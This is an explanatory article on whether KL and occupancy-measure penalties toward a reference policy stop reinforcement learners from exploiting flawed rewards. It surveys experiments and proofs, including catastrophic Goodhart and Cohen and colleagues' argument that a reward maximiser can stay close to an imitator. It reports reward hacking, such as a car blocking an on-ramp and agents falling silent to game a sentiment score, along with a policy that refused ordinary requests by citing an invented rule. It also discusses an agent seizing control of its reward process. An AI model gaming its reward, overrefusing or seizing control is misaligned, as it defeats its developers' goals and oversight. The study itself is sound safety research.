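- In pandemic control, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The reference imitates hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.
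- In glucose control, the policy doses insulin for a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The reference imitates a standard dosing algorithm.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. The reference is a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

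The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher rewards are better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| per-step KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
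| per-step chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| state occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| state occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| state-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| state-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy hacked its proxy. In the traffic task, a car stopped permanently on the on-ramp, which let cars already on the highway keep their speed but blocked the cars behind it.

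The penalties differ most clearly in glucose control. Per-step KL did not beat the reference at any of the 14 strengths tested, while the best occupancy penalty came close to training on the true reward. A policy under the per-step penalty gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so its actions stayed close, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes the glucose level, so an occupancy penalty also penalizes that drift.

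The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In traffic, per-step KL achieved most of the improvement, and the chi-squared penalty on state occupancy did worse than either per-step penalty. In pandemic control, every penalised policy still did far worse than the policy trained on the true reward. The gridworld was a favourable case, because its reference policy had already been trained on the true reward.

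All these scores also depend on using the true reward to choose the penalty strength. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can't do this when the true reward is unknown. The choice matters a lot. In the traffic environment, the state-action chi-squared penalty scored −1.15 at λ = 0.00004 but −54.35 at a quarter of that strength.

### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a policy in a complex simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference's. It assigns a number d(s, a) to each pair, and training minimises

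E_policy[ ln(1 + e^−d) ] + E_reference[ ln(1 + e^d) ]

The best possible discriminator outputs d = ln(μ_π/μ_ref). If the policy visits a pair 20 times as often as the reference, d is ln 20, or about 3. The training program uses these outputs to estimate the chi-squared divergence and to lower the reward for pairs that the policy visits too often. It then updates the policy with PPO, collects new trajectories and trains the discriminator again.

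The estimate is least reliable for states the reference rarely or never visits, which is where it matters most. A state where the reference spends a millionth of its time appears on average 0.1 times in a batch of 100,000 steps, the size used for glucose control. For a state the reference never visits, the correct output is infinite, but a network with little training gives a modest number. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated the discriminator too few times, and that the policies it trained still spent time in states the reference never reached. Training the discriminator for longer reduced that time considerably.

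Liu and colleagues detected no such states in pandemic or glucose control. They caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events, and they consider handling such events reliably an open problem.

Chi-squared makes estimation errors worse because it uses e^d, so one extreme output can dominate the average. Laidlaw and colleagues drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence and cap the penalty at each step. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training. Caps ten times larger or smaller gave similar scores, but any cap limits the penalty for the most unfamiliar states.

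The glucose results include a case where the guarantee failed in practice. At λ = 0.05, the largest value the theorem can require, the state-action chi-squared penalty gave a median score of −113.3, well below the reference's −72.6. The theorem rules this out for an exact optimum, so the low score probably comes from imperfect training or errors in estimating the divergence.

### When the good policy is far from the reference

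An occupancy penalty helps only if hacking takes the policy further from the reference than honest behaviour does, by enough to offset the extra proxy reward. Suppose the best honest policy gains 10 points of proxy reward at a distance of 2, and the hack gains 30 points at a distance of 4. After the penalty, the honest policy beats the reference only if the penalty weight λ is below 5, and it beats the hack only if λ is above 10, so no λ works. If the hack were at a distance of 10, any λ between 2.5 and 5 would work.

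Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a workable λ exists. In each of four gridworlds, they trained a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy that learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any λ ranks the true-reward policy above the other two. The table gives the share of ten training runs in which such a λ exists, for two ways of adding randomness to the policies.

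| Randomness and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favours higher-valued actions, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| favours higher-valued actions, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the rocks-and-diamonds game, a switch makes pushing rocks appear ten times as valuable as collecting diamonds, and no λ worked in any run. This is compatible with Theorem 5.1, which guarantees only that the policy does no worse than the reference. The test compares just three policies, so a penalty might select a fourth that improves on the reference without hacking.

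### Single replies and multi-turn agents

In standard RLHF, each episode ends after one answer, and the model does not affect which prompts it receives. If the whole answer counts as one action, the divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the average divergence between the trained and reference models' answers, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared only KL with chi-squared in their chatbot experiment.

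For KL, the equality also holds when each token counts as a step. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text, so each state includes every choice the model made to reach it. The per-token divergences have to be summed, not averaged, and standard RLHF already sums them.

An agent that uses tools over many turns affects what it sees next, and its reward often depends on the state of files or accounts, which many different transcripts can produce. Suppose one agent rewords its messages, at a total KL of 50 nats, but runs the same commands as the reference. Another differs from the reference only in its chance of deleting a backup, which rises from one in a million to 10%, at a total KL of 1.06 nats. A penalty on tokens is almost 50 times as large for the rewording agent as for the deleting agent. A penalty on the final state of the files would be zero for the rewording agent and 1.06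 nats for the deleting agent.

Zhu and colleagues measured how far a trained language agent's whole trajectories moved from the original model, using successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Under the original model, the average negative log-probability of the trained agent's actions was 12.20, not much higher than the 10.25 for the original model's own actions. Yet by the end of a run, the trained agent's trajectories had a log-ratio of about 228, so they were about 10⁹⁹ times as probable under the trained model as under the original.

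The two measurements cover different text, since the log-ratio includes the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The figure of 228 is also not an estimate of the KL, because it leaves out failed runs. The original model's successful runs had a log-ratio of 26, while the average log-ratio over all its runs could not be above zero, so counting only successes clearly raises the result. But if the true KL were anywhere near 228 nats, the event bound would be useless for these agents.

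A limit on answers also leaves other text unconstrained. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) tracked the probability that a model would generate the questions in its training data. With a fixed KL budget for the answers, divergence on the answers stayed nearly flat, while divergence on the questions kept rising throughout training. In ordinary training this doesn't necessarily change the questions the model sees, because they come from a dataset. It could matter for a system that writes its own tasks or instructs other copies of itself.

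A model's divergence from a reference can stay roughly level from turn to turn in a conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) gave several models instructions that increasingly conflicted and compared their outputs with those of GPT-4.1, the reference. The KL per turn fluctuated around a steady level, about 15 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 17.5 for one with 8 billion. These models had no penalty tying them to GPT-4.1, so the result doesn't show how well such a penalty works. Even when the KL per turn is steady, the chain rule implies that the total grows in proportion to the number of turns.

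## Does closeness to the reference stop a policy from exploiting a flawed reward?

A proxy reward is most reliable for behaviour like the reference model's, because designers build and check it on such behaviour. Staying close to the reference should therefore limit reward hacking. Experiments on language models broadly support this, but they also show true reward falling at distances that ordinary training reaches. For some kinds of reward error, proofs show that a policy can exploit the error however small the allowed distance.

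### Reward and the square root of KL

While training their chatbots, Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model. The square root appears because moving a weight by a short distance δ raises the reward by about gδ but raises the KL by about ½Fδ², where g is the slope of the reward and F is the Fisher information. The gain in reward is then proportional to √KL, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

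This score came from the proxy, so it could not reveal reward hacking. To look for hacking, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and scored them with both. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Reward models trained on similar data can share mistakes, so the first model may have overestimated the policies' quality by more than this gap.

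### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the shortfall directly by replacing human judges with a model. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, served as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

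They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Writing d for √KL, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score R followed

R = d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n

R = d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

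The score starts at zero for the reference. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, reinforcement learning would reach its best gold score at 20 nats and lose the whole gain by 148 nats. (The second formula fails very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite.)

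Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models allowed higher gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. However, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

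None of these runs used a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policies stopped moving away from the reference sooner, but their gold score at any given KL was the same as before, so for the gold score the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Even without the penalty, PPO restrains each update, so the earlier runs had some protection against fast drift.

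### Measurements since then

The curve also appears in *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

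Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and the proxies were language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict the gold judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 9. Most policies eventually earned close to a perfect 9 from the proxy they trained against. The gold judge's scores had fallen by the end of training for every size of proxy, although they peaked higher and fell later with larger proxies. A KL penalty did not prevent this decline at the strengths they tried. A strong enough penalty would prevent it by holding the policy at the reference, but that would also stop the policy from learning.

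A gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people, so the true reward may start to fall before the gold curve does. When proxies wrote out their reasoning before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising, but inspection of the answers showed that exploitation had continued. The gold judge gave high scores to one trained policy that refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. Another judge, GPT-4.1, also rated this policy's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

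Gao and colleagues saw that more comparison data helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one in a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply. A policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K), and M comparisons can support a gain of at most

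σ · √( 2 ln(1 + 2pM) )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the reference stops helping once K passes roughly ln(pM). With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data allows only 37% more gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score across dataset sizes, but ln M explained 99.0%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the best gold score grows slowly with data than that the exact formula holds. The experiments also selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

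### When large errors are not rare enough

A KL penalty discourages a policy from making answers that are rare under the reference much more likely, so its protection depends on how rare the badly overrated answers are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. Otherwise it has a *light tail*, as a bell curve does.

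Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t² for any t above 1. The reference then gives a reply with an error above one million once in a trillion times. Now raise the total probability of these replies to 0.1% and scale down all the others slightly. The KL is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

The average proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. (The actual figure is about 2,000, because errors above one million average two million.) If the error is independent of true value, the average true value does not change. Choosing even rarer replies gives a larger gain for a smaller penalty:

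| Replies made more likely | Chance under the reference | New chance | KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| error above one million | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | at least 1,000 |
| error above one billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 | at least 100,000 |
| error above one trillion | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.001% | 0.0004 | at least 10 million |

Kwa and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. If the policy gives replies with reward above t a total probability of c/t, the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the reference is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)) nats, where X is the reward of a reply drawn from the reference. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, which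 says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

A larger β does not help, because a policy further down the table always gains more reward than the penalty subtracts. In the formula for the KL optimum, Z is infinite and no optimal policy exists. By contrast, if the tail were light, with the chance of an error above t equal to e^(−t), the move in the first row would require a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats.

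Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. If V and X follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2, multiplying the reference by exp(U/β) raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. At β = 1, the policy gains 1 point of true value and 4 points of error; at β = 0.5, it gains 2 and 8. In this example, error makes up four fifths of the proxy gain at every β, but the true value keeps rising as β falls.

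The catastrophic result shows that bad policies exist close to the reference, but training may not find them. A run that samples a million answers will almost certainly not include any of the one-in-a-trillion replies. Kwa and colleagues expect that a penalised run would more likely increase both reward and KL, which could still allow true gains. They consider the failure more likely when training caps the KL or adjusts β to hold it at a target. Once the proxy reward is large, such a policy can gain more by making its hacks more extreme, while its ordinary answers get worse, than by hacking less often.

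### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are a less realistic reference than Llama's texts.

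Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The chat model's log-probability for the best sequence they found was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 0.01 × (1,340 + ln 0.01), or about 13.35 nats, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. They therefore found nothing like the enormous gains at low KL in the table.

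These tests covered two small models, and the search could try only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. They also measured the tail of the reward, not the error, though Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely that two heavy tails would cancel out. Other rewards may behave differently. For example, financial returns have heavy tails, so an agent rewarded with trading profits could face the catastrophic case. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses.

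A reward with fixed limits, such as the 0 to 9 scores given by the judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained, cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. This rules out the catastrophic case, but policies can still exploit the reward, so the more ordinary decline that Gao and colleagues measured remains possible.

### Rare answers that the judge overrates

Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to dependence between error and true value. If the answers that the proxy overrates most are also bad, optimising the proxy selects for bad answers. In a small example that reproduces the rise and fall, the reference gives ordinary answers 89.9% of the time, good ones 10% and bad ones 0.1%. The proxy correctly scores ordinary answers 0 and good ones 1, but it scores bad answers +3 when their true reward is −3. The table shows the exact KL optimum for several values of β.

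| β | Good answers | Bad answers | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.4% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 5.2% | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 20% | 0.95 | −0.23 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 96% | 2.92 | −2.85 | 6.55 |

At first the policy mostly shifts from ordinary answers to good ones, because good answers are common enough in the reference that favoring them incurs only a small penalty. As β falls, the higher proxy reward of the bad answers outweighs the penalty for their rarity. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect that the true reward peaked near β = 1.

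Ordinary checks can easily miss such errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler case with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose the reference produces bad outputs 0.1% of the time, and each has a true reward of −1 but a judged reward of +1, while the good output's true and judged rewards are both 0. The judge's average squared error under the reference is only 0.004, but the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces bad outputs 96% of the time.

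One proposed alternative to a stronger penalty is to correct the judge before training, using expert labels on a small number of outputs. Typical outputs rarely include the judge's worst mistakes, so the proposed method, *envelope sampling*, starts from a model already optimised against the flawed judge and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. The experts then see the kinds of answers that training would produce by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

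In their model, a label corrects the judge only on the exact output that the expert saw. With K = 100 and the other numbers as above, their theorem guarantees that labelling about 1,500 envelope samples removes every error with 95% probability, provided the envelope's settings allow for large enough errors in the judge. With 71,000 labelled samples from the original model instead, there is at least a 95% probability that the optimised policy still gives bad outputs more than 72% of the time. A real judge would generalise from its corrections, so the gap should be smaller in practice. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but using ordinary samples did not.

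Bai and colleagues used a related remedy in 2022. They repeatedly collected new human comparisons of their trained chatbots' answers and retrained the reward model on them. In a test with equal amounts of data, people preferred the chatbot whose reward model had learned partly from these newer comparisons.

### Games where no penalty strength works

In the examples so far, some value of β gives a better result than the reference. But in the gridworld test by Opryshko and colleagues, described earlier, there was often no penalty strength λ at which the policy trained on the true reward ranked above both the safe reference and the hacking policy. If the hacking policy earns more proxy reward than the good policy and is no further from the reference, it ranks higher at every λ.

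Besides comparing only three fixed policies, the test has other limits:

- The outcome depends on how the experimenters add randomness. Switching from policies that favour higher-valued actions to ones that take 5% random actions made a workable λ more common in box moving but less common in the absent-supervisor game.
- Each version of the test had only ten runs per game. If a workable λ existed 20% of the time, ten runs would still all fail about 11% of the time.
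- The reference learned in a version of each game without the opportunity to hack. A different reference might lie closer to the good policy.

The test favors the penalty in one respect, because it allows a different λ for each run, while a developer would have to choose one in advance.

Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative that predicts how learning from each new experience would change the policy, and discards experiences that would lower the score under the agent's current estimate of reward. They also test a simpler method, in which the agent learns a reward model from data without hacking, freezes it, and then trains on its predictions instead of the observed rewards. This matched training on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds, where no penalty strength worked. It failed badly in the absent-supervisor game, where the penalty did best. Freezing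 the reward model and keeping the policy close to the reference can therefore protect against different failures.

### What the penalty gains over unpenalised training

When a workable penalty strength exists, the benefit can be large. In a chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The penalty prevented a loss of about 7 points and allowed a gain of 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs.

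Even the per-step KL penalty avoided nearly all of the loss that unpenalised training caused in their four control tasks too. The penalty also costs much less than collecting new expert labels.

These comparisons show that limiting distance helps, but not that a penalty is the best way to limit it. If Gao and colleagues' result carries over, stopping an unpenalised chatbot run at the right moment would give the same true reward as using a penalty. In practice, the penalty is useful because the policy settles down, so the developers don't have to stop training just as true reward peaks. They still need an independent measure of true reward to choose β or decide when to stop.

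## What if the reference is only an imitation of behaviour we trust?

The protection from a penalty for leaving the reference is limited by how well the reference behaves. For a language model, the reference is usually a network that has learned to predict what people write. Developers may trust those people, but the penalty measures distance from the network. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable reinforcement learner can exploit differences between the people and the network's predictions of them, and that more training data reduces these differences very slowly.

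### Two small divergences and an infinite one

A policy can be close in KL to the reference, and the reference close to the people it imitates (the *demonstrators*), while the policy is infinitely far from the demonstrators. This is possible because KL, unlike a true distance, does not satisfy the *triangle inequality*. For distances on a map, the inequality guarantees that two towns each within 5 kilometres of a third are at most 10 kilometres apart.

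Suppose the demonstrators never take some dangerous action, the reference gives it a 1% chance, and the policy copies the reference. Then

KL(demonstrators ‖ reference) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0

KL(policy ‖ demonstrators) = ∞

Replacing 1% with a smaller number can make the first divergence arbitrarily small, but the last is still infinite. This is Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1. Imitation training reduces only the first divergence, which averages over what the demonstrators do, so leaving a little probability on something they never do barely increases that divergence.

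The problem also arises when the demonstrators' probability of doing something is small but not zero. Suppose they do it once in a million trajectories, but the reference gives it a probability of one in a thousand. By the event bound given earlier, a policy within 1 nat of the demonstrators could do it at most 9.5% of the time, while one within 1 nat of the reference could do it 22% of the time.

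### What an ideal predictor cannot rule out

Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that the problem remains even for *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical idealisation of learning from data. It starts with every model that a computer program can express, gives each a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the program, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the models' predictions. Simpler models start with more weight, and no model that fits the data is ever ruled out.

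The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any model of the demonstrators. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and from then on chooses whatever actions maximise the reward.
2. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens for the first time, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
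4. Every model has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximiser gives it. The log-ratio can never exceed Δ · ln 2, and neither can its average, the KL.

The result is

KL(reward maximiser ‖ predictor) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))

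(The published theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser limit that also holds.) K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job.

- K(U) is the length of a program that computes U, the total score the agent maximises. Adding up rewards takes very little code.
- K(E) is the length of a program that recognises the event. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an action that is likely to send an email to the White House.
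- K(v · ξ(h)) is the length of a program that outputs one number. Here v is the score that the policy has to beat, which can be anything below the best achievable score, and ξ(h) is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The search for a good policy uses their product to know when to stop. Adjusting v can make the product easy to describe, perhaps at some cost in score.
- The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. It is the same for every event, time and episode length.

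The formula doesn't include the demonstrators' standards. The demonstrators might never behave like a reward maximiser after E, but the predictor has no data on them after E, so it can't rule out that they would.

Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character program. The limit is then 693 nats, which would be a lot for one chatbot answer, but it covers everything the agent does from E onwards. Over a million tokens, it averages 0.0007 nats per token. With β = 0.001, the strength Bai and colleagues used, the penalty for the whole switch would be at most 0.69 points of reward. The policy can also copy the reference until E happens. This adds no KL, so by the chain rule the policy still has its whole KL budget for later.

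This is dangerous if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the highest reward permanently only by seizing control of the process that rewards it. To rule out that policy, a KL limit would have to stay below the policy's divergence from the reference for every new event the agent might meet.

### Why more data helps so little

The formula has no term for the amount of training data. More data matters only because events that have already happened are no longer new, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated event, which raises K(E).

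The limit rises very slowly as the history grows, because reaching time step T is always a new event. A program that recognises this event only has to contain T, and writing down any number up to a trillion takes about 40 bits plus a small overhead. A history 1,000 times as long adds about 10 bits, which raises the limit by 7 nats.

Some large numbers, such as 10^100, have much shorter descriptions. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove in Proposition 2 that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time. The next very simple event may lie far beyond the agent's working life, so the proposition overstates the practical danger. But the growth of 10 bits per factor of 1,000 doesn't depend on such distant events. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving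 cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference for the teacher.

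A fixed penalty per token did not work. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the limit into the network, giving the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They ran three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

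The agents learned to reply with silence. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns take so few tokens that many of them fit into an episode. The first empty lines diverged sharply from Mixtral, which rarely predicts an empty line in an ordinary conversation. After a few of them, though, Mixtral predicted more, so continuing added almost no divergence. The 20-nat agent also used part of its budget to switch once from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for that switch, and it fell silent less reliably, but it too used most of its budget in the first few replies.

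GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often each side won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. Mixtral | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. Mixtral | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

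Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode to 512 tokens without changing the total KL budget, which halved the average KL per token. Silence stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because the agent had already incurred the KL of switching to silence and more of the conversation came after the switch. If KL per token determined how strange a conversation looks, silence should have become rarer. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL rather than the average per token.

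Cohen and colleagues argue that the policy was further from the human demonstrators than from Mixtral. If a policy that always stays silent were within 10 nats of real teachers, those teachers would have to stay silent in at least one conversation in 22,000 (e^10). Cohen and colleagues find that implausible when a student is saying things like "I didn't want to bother you." The arithmetic depends on the agent falling silent nearly every time. If it fell silent in only half of its episodes, the same argument would put it more than 10 nats from real teachers only if they fell silent in fewer than about one in two billion conversations.

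The experiment supports well the theory's claim that a predictor can give a simple, unhuman pattern enough probability for reinforcement learning to settle on it with little penalty. It does not test the most worrying part of the theory. In the theorem, the policy is simple because it maximises reward, and "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. In the experiment, silence was simple in its own right and happened to earn high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

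These results have other limits. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network may give a complicated conditional strategy far less probability than the ideal predictor would. The theorem also shows only that a reward-maximising policy with a small penalty exists, and training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail result has the same limit for their bad policies. The evidence from language models covers one task with one base model, although the agent needed little power to find the exploit, training only a single layer on top of Mixtral's activations.

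A reply to the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a classifier. It suggested penalising divergence at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. A summary saying that a teacher ignored a student would look odd, even if each further blank line were easy to predict. The reply also pointed out that a penalty towards the true demonstrators should have this effect automatically, if it could be computed.

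### An imitator that underestimates and asks

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing how the reference handles its own uncertainty. The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action.

Like the ideal predictor, this imitator keeps many models of the demonstrators and updates their weights. It ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it. If these models assign different probabilities, the minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a demonstrator what to do.

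Suppose one leading model gives "reply" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it replies with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with the remaining 0.2. If a third model predicts that the demonstrators will do something drastic, an ordinary average would give that action some probability. The minimum gives it none, because the other two models don't predict it. A rogue variant of the kind in Theorem 1 can therefore make the imitator ask more often but can't make a bad action more likely.

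The guarantee takes one line. If the true model of the demonstrators is in the leading group, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so

KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ demonstrators)

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrators, and it assigns zero probability to anything they would never do. The chance that the true model ever leaves the leading group is at most α divided by the true model's starting weight.

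The imitator also asks less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities is finite, even over an infinite lifetime. An imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t would meet this condition, because the cubes add up to about 2.6. It would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop completely.

They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent and set α to 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, or 1.5% of the time, and no client quit. The theorem's guarantee is far weaker, since its limit on the sum of cubes for this task is about 2 × 10^50 if every model starts with equal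 weight.

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a language model, or how to approximate it well. The set of models must include the true one, and choosing α requires a guess at that model's starting weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained networks might stand in for the leading models, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. A policy tied to this imitator must also be able to decline to act, because there may be no complete policy close to the imitator.

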